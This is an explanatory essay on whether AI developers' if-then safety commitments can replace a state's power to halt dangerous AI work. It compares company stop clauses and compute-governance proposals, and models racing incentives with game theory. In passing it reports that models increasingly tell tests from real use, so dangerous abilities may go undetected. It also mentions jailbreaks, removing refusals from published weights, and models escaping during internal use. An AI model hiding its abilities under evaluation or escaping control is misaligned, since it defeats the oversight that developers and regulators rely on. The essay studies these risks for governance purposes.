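# Can AI developers' if-then commitments replace a state's power to stop them?

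## What is an if-then commitment, and what would it have to replace?

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer to keep its precautions in step with its models. If a model has dangerous capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped shape the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, when it was about a year old. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made such commitments. They are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each has published a safety framework, which lists the capabilities it regards as dangerous, the safeguards it would then require and how it would decide. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can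 do dangerous things on their own.

A state could address the same dangers by finding out who is training what, ordering a developer to stop, and punishing one that carried on. The people who devised if-then commitments did not offer them as a replacement for these powers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote in the founding text, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Karnofsky likewise thought that developers would eventually need stricter rules than they would write for themselves. Still, the pledges arrived before most of the laws, so it is useful to know how much of a state's work they can do.

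### One promise taken apart

Karnofsky's worked example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress. Few people know how to produce such weapons, and very few of those would want to. The model would give that knowledge to anyone with access to it.

The commitment starts from a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes to the Carnegie Endowment paper, he roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. He says a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent, but he doesn't specify how much damage counts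 as catastrophic.

A threshold describes a real-world ability, and a developer needs a test to tell whether a model has it. The ideal test would recruit people who fit the threshold's description, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean a real weapon. Developers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the model's part over a chat channel to find out where novices get stuck. As of 2024, they mostly asked the model written questions about chemistry and biology. A model that cannot answer these questions is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but answering them doesn't show that a model is one. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone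 could practically run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes one, he argued, the developer should act as though the model may well have crossed the threshold, since no better test remains.

Tests also give wrong results. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it memorised similar problems during training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Developers were therefore facing a version of Karnofsky's hypothetical example within about a year of his writing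 it.

One remedy is to have the tests trigger before a model reaches the dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's first policy, as Karnofsky quotes it, the company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more processing. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the ability would appear. A model that just misses triggering one test can then grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of that ability. The margin holds if ability rises fairly smoothly with compute and if the company has judged the sixfold distance correctly. It is hard to know whether that distance is right for an ability that no model has yet shown.

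Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, can also remove the refusals. Karnofsky's example therefore requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A red team, a group that deliberately attacks the safeguards, can check the first by trying to get the advice and failing. Security is harder to certify, since a single weakness can defeat the other protections.

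If the developer cannot meet both requirements, it should not deploy the model or even store it until it can. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. Without this clause, the commitment would be a plan for safety work with no consequence for falling behind.

Somebody has to look at the results and declare the condition met. Karnofsky's example does not name that person, and he wrote it so that either a company or a regulator could adopt it. In the corporate policies he surveyed, the decision stayed inside the company. OpenAI's policy let its board see the reports and decisions, Anthropic's promised to share test results with its governing bodies, and both mentioned outside audits. These are weaker safeguards than letting the board decide or giving an auditor a right of access. Later reviews found similar weaknesses across the industry.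 *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five large developers, but some still did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

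### How the idea spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its text on September 26, 2023, a week after the first such policy, Anthropic's, took effect. Anthropic credited METR and the researcher Paul Christiano with the idea. METR's text had five components: limits (which observations would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The response component covered whether a developer was prepared to pause further improvements if it could not raise its protections in time.

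Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy on "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level required stricter measures than the one below, and the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the requirements for its models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally. It deliberately left the policy unfinished, defining level 2, where it placed its models at the time, and level 3, and promising to define level 4 before it trained its first level-3 model.

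OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more joined later. Twelve companies had published policies by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both. That count is from December 2025, and several developers have rewritten their frameworks since. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI.

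### Release, internal use and training

A company that announces a "pause" may mean holding back a release, restricting what its own staff do with a model, or halting training. The differences matter because harms can arise during training, during internal use, or after release.

Holding back a release keeps a model away from customers who would misuse it. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the release decision is also the company's last chance to control the model, since nobody can recall the copies. But an unreleased model is still on the company's servers, where a thief can steal it and the company's own engineers can keep using it.

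Some of the gravest risks arise even if a model is never released to customers. Anthropic counted misuse by its own staff as a deployment risk, and a model escaping during internal use as a risk of merely possessing it. A model that can automate AI research would do its most consequential work inside the company that built it. In METR's bioweapons example, therefore, a developer that cannot prevent harmful use must not deploy the model even internally. Restricting internal use reduces these risks, but does little against someone who steals the weights.

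The surest way to prevent a model from being stolen is not to build it. This is why METR said that strong security had to be in place before it was safe to build such a model, and why Anthropic tied its training decisions to what it called containment measures. A training halt still leaves the company with every model it has already trained. Its effect also depends on what counts as training. Developers first put a model through pretraining, in which it learns from a large body of data, and then through reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for succeeding at tasks. A company could suspend one and continue the other, so a halt that covered only pretraining could leave a model getting steadily more capable. METR used "scaling" broadly enough to include fine-tuning, better prompting and new tools, which was sensible because Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly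 come from work done after the initial training.

### What a state would need

State-backed stopping power is a government's ability to detect prohibited AI work, order it to end and impose consequences if it continues. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) designs a "Compute Pause Button", and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where such controls would fail. Both papers are designs for a system that governments would still have to build, and *How to Catch a GPU* expressly leaves aside legal and commercial obstacles.

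The state has to know who owns the computing capacity. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but located the facilities housing only 15 percent of them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with powers to demand records should do better, though nobody has shown how much better.

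To detect a forbidden training run inside a known data centre, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work that the operator declared. If they remained unsure, they could have the power cut. Satellites can reliably find hidden sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, more of the relevant sites fall below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of the system to fail.

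These proposals also use a different trigger from the pledges. Al Ramiah and colleagues would base the trigger on the amount of computation in a training run, with 10^25 operations as one possible ceiling, because officials can count operations before a model exists and tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. But a fixed ceiling can also restrict harmless models, and it goes out of date as efficiency improves, so somebody has to keep revising it.

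Detection is of little use without legal authority to order a halt. In a small example of such an order, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, 2026, telling it to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, though it considered the underlying problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The government acted quickly and Anthropic complied, but the order covered access to finished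 models and doesn't show that a government could find and halt a training run.

Penalties give a developer a reason to obey when obeying is expensive. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation, where employers withhold tax in advance and auditors later pursue whatever is unpaid. For AI, the advance measures would be licences and checks on chip buyers, and the later ones would be fines and the seizure of chips.

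All of this applies only within the state's borders unless the state can also reach foreign developers. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment offer some leverage because few firms make either, but they cannot recover hardware that has already been exported. Epoch attributes about 1.12 million of the chips in its count to China. To halt work on those chips, other governments would need China's agreement or some means of pressure beyond the chip trade.

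### Five requirements of a credible stop

No agreed standard exists for when a halt deserves the reliance of others. A credible stop, as the term is used from here on, is one that meets five requirements:

1. Someone notices that the trigger has occurred.
2. Someone is bound to act on it.
3. Outsiders can check that the work has stopped.
4. The halt lasts while rivals are tempted to continue.
5. It covers everyone able to cross the threshold.

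METR's five components relate mainly to the first three. The other two concern the rest of the industry, which no company's policy governs. METR acknowledged the danger that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones continued.

Suppose a developer with a published framework trains a model, and its testers find that the model can guide a novice through a harmless task as hard as growing a dangerous pathogen. The framework lists that ability and the testers report it within a week, so the pledge meets the first requirement, detecting the danger. The framework then calls for "leadership" to review the result, and leadership delays the release but lets the company's engineers keep using the model. The document is ambiguous about whether anyone had to do more. Outsiders can read a blog post about the delay but cannot tell whether training continues. Two months later, a company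 that never signed anything publishes the weights of an equally capable model, making the knowledge available to everyone. The developer has broken no promise, but its pledge fails completely on coverage because it does not bind the second company.

A government could also miss the same model. If the state licenses only training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, and the developer has found a method efficient enough to stay below it, officials may never hear of the model. They would then have no reason to order a halt or send inspectors to verify it, even though they had the power to do both.

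## Which developers have promised to stop, and at what point?

The widest promise to stop came out of the AI summit in Seoul, where companies left the stopping point to be set later. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated May 21, 2024, each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to continue only if it judged that safeguards kept the remaining risk below them. If no safeguards could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government announced that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made this promise alongside American ones.

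The companies did not agree on a common threshold. Each would set its own, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and publish it in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The agreement did not assign anyone to inspect the frameworks. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in their assessments, so a company could comply by saying that none did. Until a company publishes its framework, outsiders cannot tell what would trigger its Seoul promise.

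METR lists which of the twenty signatories have published a framework:

| | Signed at the summit | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR counts neither document among the twelve frameworks for severe risks.

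Six of the twelve companies wrote no complete stop clause, the part of a framework that says when training, internal use or release must halt. In December 2025, METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, xAI and Naver had set conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither.

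### Six stop clauses compared

The OpenAI row in this table comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The others describe the versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Developer | Trigger | What stops | Wording that loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" capability | Release at High, further development at Critical | The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards |
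| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Development and release, by implication | Work may continue "if, for example," the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Meta | "High" or "critical" risk of a catastrophic attack | Release at high, development at critical | The model must "uniquely enable" the attack |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot "sufficiently mitigate" | Development and release | "Sufficiently" |
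| Amazon | A critical capability that safeguards fail to contain | Release | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| xAI | A failing score on a test of refusals or honesty | Release | Thresholds that xAI "may utilize" |

Amazon has made a firm commitment that if tests show its safeguards cannot contain a model's critical capability, it will not deploy the model until it has better safeguards. Amazon lists automated AI research as a critical capability, but a bar on release does little to reduce that danger unless Amazon counts use by its own staff as deployment.

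xAI is unusual in committing to numbers. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. An outsider with the same questions could check both results, which is more than most frameworks allow. However, the biology test measures how often a model refuses, so a model with expert knowledge of weapons passes if it refuses reliably. The honesty test is lenient, since a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass.

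Microsoft says it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. No level of capability triggers the pause by itself. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk and aims for safeguards that keep the rating at medium, so it need never pause if it is confident in its safeguards. Even a medium-risk model, by Microsoft's definition, can give some help to a scientist with a doctorate who is developing a known chemical or biological weapon.

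Meta would withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that "uniquely" enabled such an attack if it could not reduce the risk. Read literally, "uniquely" excludes a model whose help attackers could already get elsewhere. During the pause, Meta would also investigate whether an attacker still faced other obstacles. If it found any, it would write new threat scenarios and reassess the model, perhaps at a lower level of risk. That makes sense when the obstacle is real, as when an attacker has instructions but no laboratory, but Meta would be judging this itself while wanting to resume training. Its thresholds covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that could automate AI research would not have triggered a stop.

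Google DeepMind instead wrote its rule as a permission to continue. Version 3.0 of its framework listed examples of when the company would consider a model that had reached a critical level acceptable for further development or deployment. One was that safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The model's security could count as adequate if it matched what others applied to similar models, and the company could publish the weights if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. That leaves a halt for cases where none of these conditions, or others like them, applies.

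G42 has a plainer rule. It must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment safeguards the model requires, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security. A pause suits a security failure better than a limit on deployment would, because a thief can take a model that the company never released. G42 still decides which level of safeguards a model needs and whether it has reached that level.

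None of the six clauses in the table gives anyone outside the company the power to order a stop. Google DeepMind would go ahead if "we assess" that the risk is acceptable, and Microsoft would pause if "we identify" a risk it cannot mitigate. Meta's rule applies once a model "is assessed" to be critical, but it doesn't specify who makes the assessment.

### OpenAI's Critical rule

Of these six developers, OpenAI has the most explicit rule against further training. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI will not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards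 against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale.

A Critical model creates a danger without precedent. OpenAI defines the threshold separately for each category:

- **Biology and chemistry:** the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to the right equipment.
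- **Cybersecurity:** the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal.
- **Self-improvement:** the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

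At any of these levels, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so it covers models still in training.

Several things weaken OpenAI's promise to halt. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be. Elsewhere, the framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which addresses much of this problem, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. OpenAI also does not define "further development", so the halt might cover only the model that crossed the threshold, or also its successors and other models trained by the same methods. And although the halt is the strongest promise in the document, it appears in a column headed "safeguard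 guidelines".

The thresholds are high, too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the Critical threshold for cybersecurity extremely high and says OpenAI left unclear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse must provide. A high threshold avoids needless halts, but it also allows training to continue when capabilities are just below it. For self-improvement, OpenAI can apply the measure of speed only after several months of accelerated progress. By then, much of the danger it is meant to warn of would already have arrived. An early halt would therefore depend on OpenAI recognising that a model was a superhuman researcher.

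OpenAI also has to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Its framework requires automated tests before every deployment it covers, including deployments of some systems that only its own staff will use. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will also choose a point during development to test it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the test results with other evidence and may ask for deeper investigation before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

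This group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without it, since the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". When the group recommends action, it aims for steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The main check on leadership is the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. The board itself may reverse a decision or require a different one, so it can order a stop, but it has no duty to do so.

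OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Meta's "uniquely enable" condition because OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had lowered its requirements.

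OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, is weaker on training. It covers "material" risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the older Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the older framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but without the instruction to halt further development. The only outright prohibition is on deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use. OpenAI keeps both documents in use, so its commitment to halt development depends on the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own purposes.

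That older document is changing. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On August 7, 2026, it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI still had not made the expected update on September 1, when it designated Astra its first model to reach the framework's Critical threshold in *Path to Astra*.

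OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The first review fills a gap because it could keep a dangerous model from reaching employees even if OpenAI had no plans to sell it. But OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. The post describes the company's current practice and does not specify when the group must be involved.

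### How the twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks on the same 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with the quotations behind it, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

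Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Both scores are low, though the researchers acknowledge that a young field may score poorly against industries with decades of practice. They also give a company credit for making a commitment but don't measure how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so Anthropic's score is weak evidence of how safe its models are.

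The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, a promise to stop at "unacceptable risk" cannot be triggered. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could have told the board if a trigger had passed without a response.

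The researchers attribute much of this to choices that companies could change now. A company that matched the best existing score on every governance criterion would reach 75 percent, whereas the median is 20 percent. Naming the person who decides, or giving an auditor access, requires no scientific advance. The same calculation for risk analysis gives only 39 percent, perhaps because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet. Vague wording may also be prudent when a company does not know what its next model will do. But that flexibility benefits the company while leaving outsiders unable to predict how the company will act.

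Developers keep revising their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since the one that METR quoted, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework in under two years, the latest being *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, judges it an improvement overall and praises its higher security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Better safeguards would reduce the danger from a model, but they do not give anyone outside the company the authority to stop it.

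### Who has made no promise

A company without a pledge may have signed at Seoul but not published a framework, like the six in the last row of the first table. It may also never have signed, or have opened after the summit.

The Chinese developers Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI made the Seoul promise but have not published frameworks, so they have no public threshold for stopping. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not among the twenty signatories. They may have made promises in China, to the government or through an industry body, and such a promise could matter as much as a signature at Seoul. For it to work as an if-then commitment, the company would have to name a dangerous capability and say what it would stop doing.

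Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab both opened after the Seoul summit, and neither is among the agreement's twenty signatories. A new company may be years from training a dangerous model, or it may get there quickly with experienced staff and rented chips. The Seoul agreement has no mechanism to bring in such a company as it approaches the frontier. A government could apply a law to any company above a certain size or amount of computing power, whether or not the company agreed.

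Some companies in each of these groups have published model weights. Meta has done so and has also written a stop clause. But five of the six signatories without a framework have published weights too: Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax. So have DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The gap in coverage is therefore widest among companies that publish weights, which cannot be recalled after release.

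### What one open-weight release can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has several chances to prevent misuse. OpenAI's framework groups its safeguards against malicious users under robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. Robustness means the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to get around its refusals. Monitoring lets the company spot an attacker who succeeds anyway and close their account. Trust-based access restricts the most dangerous abilities to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

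Publishing the weights removes most of this protection. A user can train away the refusals and run the model on a machine that the developer cannot monitor, with no account to close. The developer can vet the first people to download the weights, but not those to whom they pass copies. A developer can build some protection into the model itself by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or trying to make the model unlearn it, but an attacker who has that material can try to train the model on it.

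The least careful developer therefore sets the level of protection against misuse. If five companies withhold a dangerous model and a sixth publishes one, an attacker can use the sixth company's model. The other five companies' restraint still leaves fewer dangerous models to steal and reduces the chance that one of their own systems escapes control. It may also delay misuse, because a dangerous ability can't spread through open-weight models until one of them reaches it. Vaccines, screening of DNA orders and software repairs can all improve in the meantime.

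An open-weight release can also weaken the promises. After the sixth company publishes its model, Meta could conclude that its own model no longer "uniquely" enables an attack and continue training without breaking its promise. OpenAI considers the danger from other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it could also invoke its clause on adjusting to rivals. That clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer, but almost any safeguard would meet this condition when anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model. The harder condition is that relaxing its rules must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, after the open-weight release had already raised the baseline risk.

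## Would a developer keep a promise that costs it ground to rivals?

A developer that halts work on a dangerous model bears the losses alone, while everyone shares the benefit. If its rivals carry on, it may also lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the stakes against slowing as enormous, with roughly 40 percent of the stock market resting on hopes for AI and American developers fearing that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A small example with invented numbers shows the incentives against keeping a promise to pause.

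### A game with two developers

Two developers, A and B, have each promised to pause. Each must now decide, without knowing what the other will choose, whether to keep that promise. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A and then to B, in arbitrary units.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A gains 1 by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Trust doesn't solve this, because A gains by continuing even when it is certain that B will pause.

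A government can solve this problem by fining any developer that continues. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, and once it is above 1, pausing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. The fine has to be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, but more than 20 if they catch one in twenty, which is five times the most a developer can win in this game. A company may be unable to pay a fine that large, so harsher fines can't always make up for poor detection. A voluntary pledge carries no fine, but a developer that breaks one may lose staff, customers or its reputation, which would have the same effect if the expected loss were worth more than 1.

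The payoffs may also understate a developer's reasons to pause. Perhaps a developer fears its own unsafe model so much that overtaking a paused rival is worth only 2 to it. A then does best to pause if B pauses and to continue if B continues. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause. Pausing is worth 3q to A, and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so A should pause if q is greater than 1/2. In this version, a credible pledge from B is useful because it can raise q.

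More rivals make this much harder. Suppose A has five rivals, and a single one that continues is enough to leave A with 0. If each rival independently pauses with probability q, the chance that all five pause is q⁵, which exceeds 1/2 only when q is above about 87 percent. If A puts q at 80 percent, that chance is only 33 percent, and A continues.

A modest expected penalty of 0.5 changes nothing in the first version of the game, but in the second it lowers the required chance that all five rivals pause from 1/2 to 1/4, so each needs to be only about 76 percent likely to pause. How much enforcement a pause needs therefore depends heavily on how tempting it is to overtake a rival that has stopped.

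### What the game leaves out

Real developers face this choice repeatedly, and they can retaliate. Suppose A and B play the first version round after round. Each pauses until it catches the other continuing, then never pauses again. A developer that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so it does no better by cheating than by keeping its promise if the chance of another round is at least 1/3.

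That calculation assumes that a developer always notices when its rival cheats. If it notices only a quarter of the time, the chance of another round has to be at least 2/3 for retaliation to deter cheating. If it never notices, retaliation can't deter anyone. Retaliation also fails if a developer expects the race to end soon. A company might expect this if it believed that a few months' lead in self-improving AI would be decisive, because its rival would then have no later round in which to punish it.

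The game also treats the developers as equal and lets them only pause or continue. A real company can delay a release while its own staff keep using the model, and it has to guess at the payoffs because nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be. The game also counts only the developers' payoffs, leaving out the public, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which each team has some level of ability and chooses how much caution to take. Caution slows a team down, and the winner's caution determines the chance of avoiding disaster. In the model, the danger grows as the teams become more hostile to one another's success. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a leader with a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions. So although evidence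 that a rival has really paused would help a developer sustain its own pause, openness could also end that pause by revealing that the rival has nearly caught up.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were more hopeful, because they treated the payoffs as changeable. Their five conditions for cooperation closely match the numbers in the game. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (a higher q), gain a lot from joint caution (the 3), and lose little by being cautious alone (the 0). It also helps if they gain little by exploiting a cautious rival (the 4) and if a race would be bad for everyone (the 1). Both papers are theoretical, so they can't show which version of the game the real developers are playing.

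### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic sets out the argument more fully in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. It argues that the risk to society depends on the total from all developers, not on any one company's share. If a careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, those others set the pace. The careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and with it much of its influence. The world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had carried on. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

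OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument in November 2026 when they called for industry-wide safety rules. They argued that without such rules, a cautious company loses out to competitors that disregard the risks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

OpenAI argues that a lone pause hurts the company that pauses, which is already an assumption of the game. Anthropic argues that a lone pause can be bad for everyone else, which requires a further assumption. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models together have a 5 percent chance. If they all continue, the total risk is about 7 percent. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 5 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if it pushes the rivals' risk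 above about 7 percent. That could happen if the rivals had been relying on the careful developer's research or had felt obliged to match its precautions.

So the argument holds only if a careful developer reduces the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds itself. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of either amount. The argument is also weakest when a company would most want to use it. An if-then commitment takes effect when a developer has a dangerous model and no adequate safeguards, so its own contribution to the risk is unusually high. If that contribution were 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the rivals' risk would have to rise from 5 percent to more than 14.5 percent for pausing to increase the total risk.

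Anthropic has partly allowed for this. If it concludes that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to its rivals, it must publish a comparison with them and explain the benefits it expects from continuing. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the risk report. These rules make that justification harder to use casually, but no more likely to be correct.

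### Can a leader afford to wait?

A leading company can pause and stay ahead as long as its lead is longer than the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied this reasoning to countries in a September 2026 essay. Discussing a possible agreement between governments, he wrote that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

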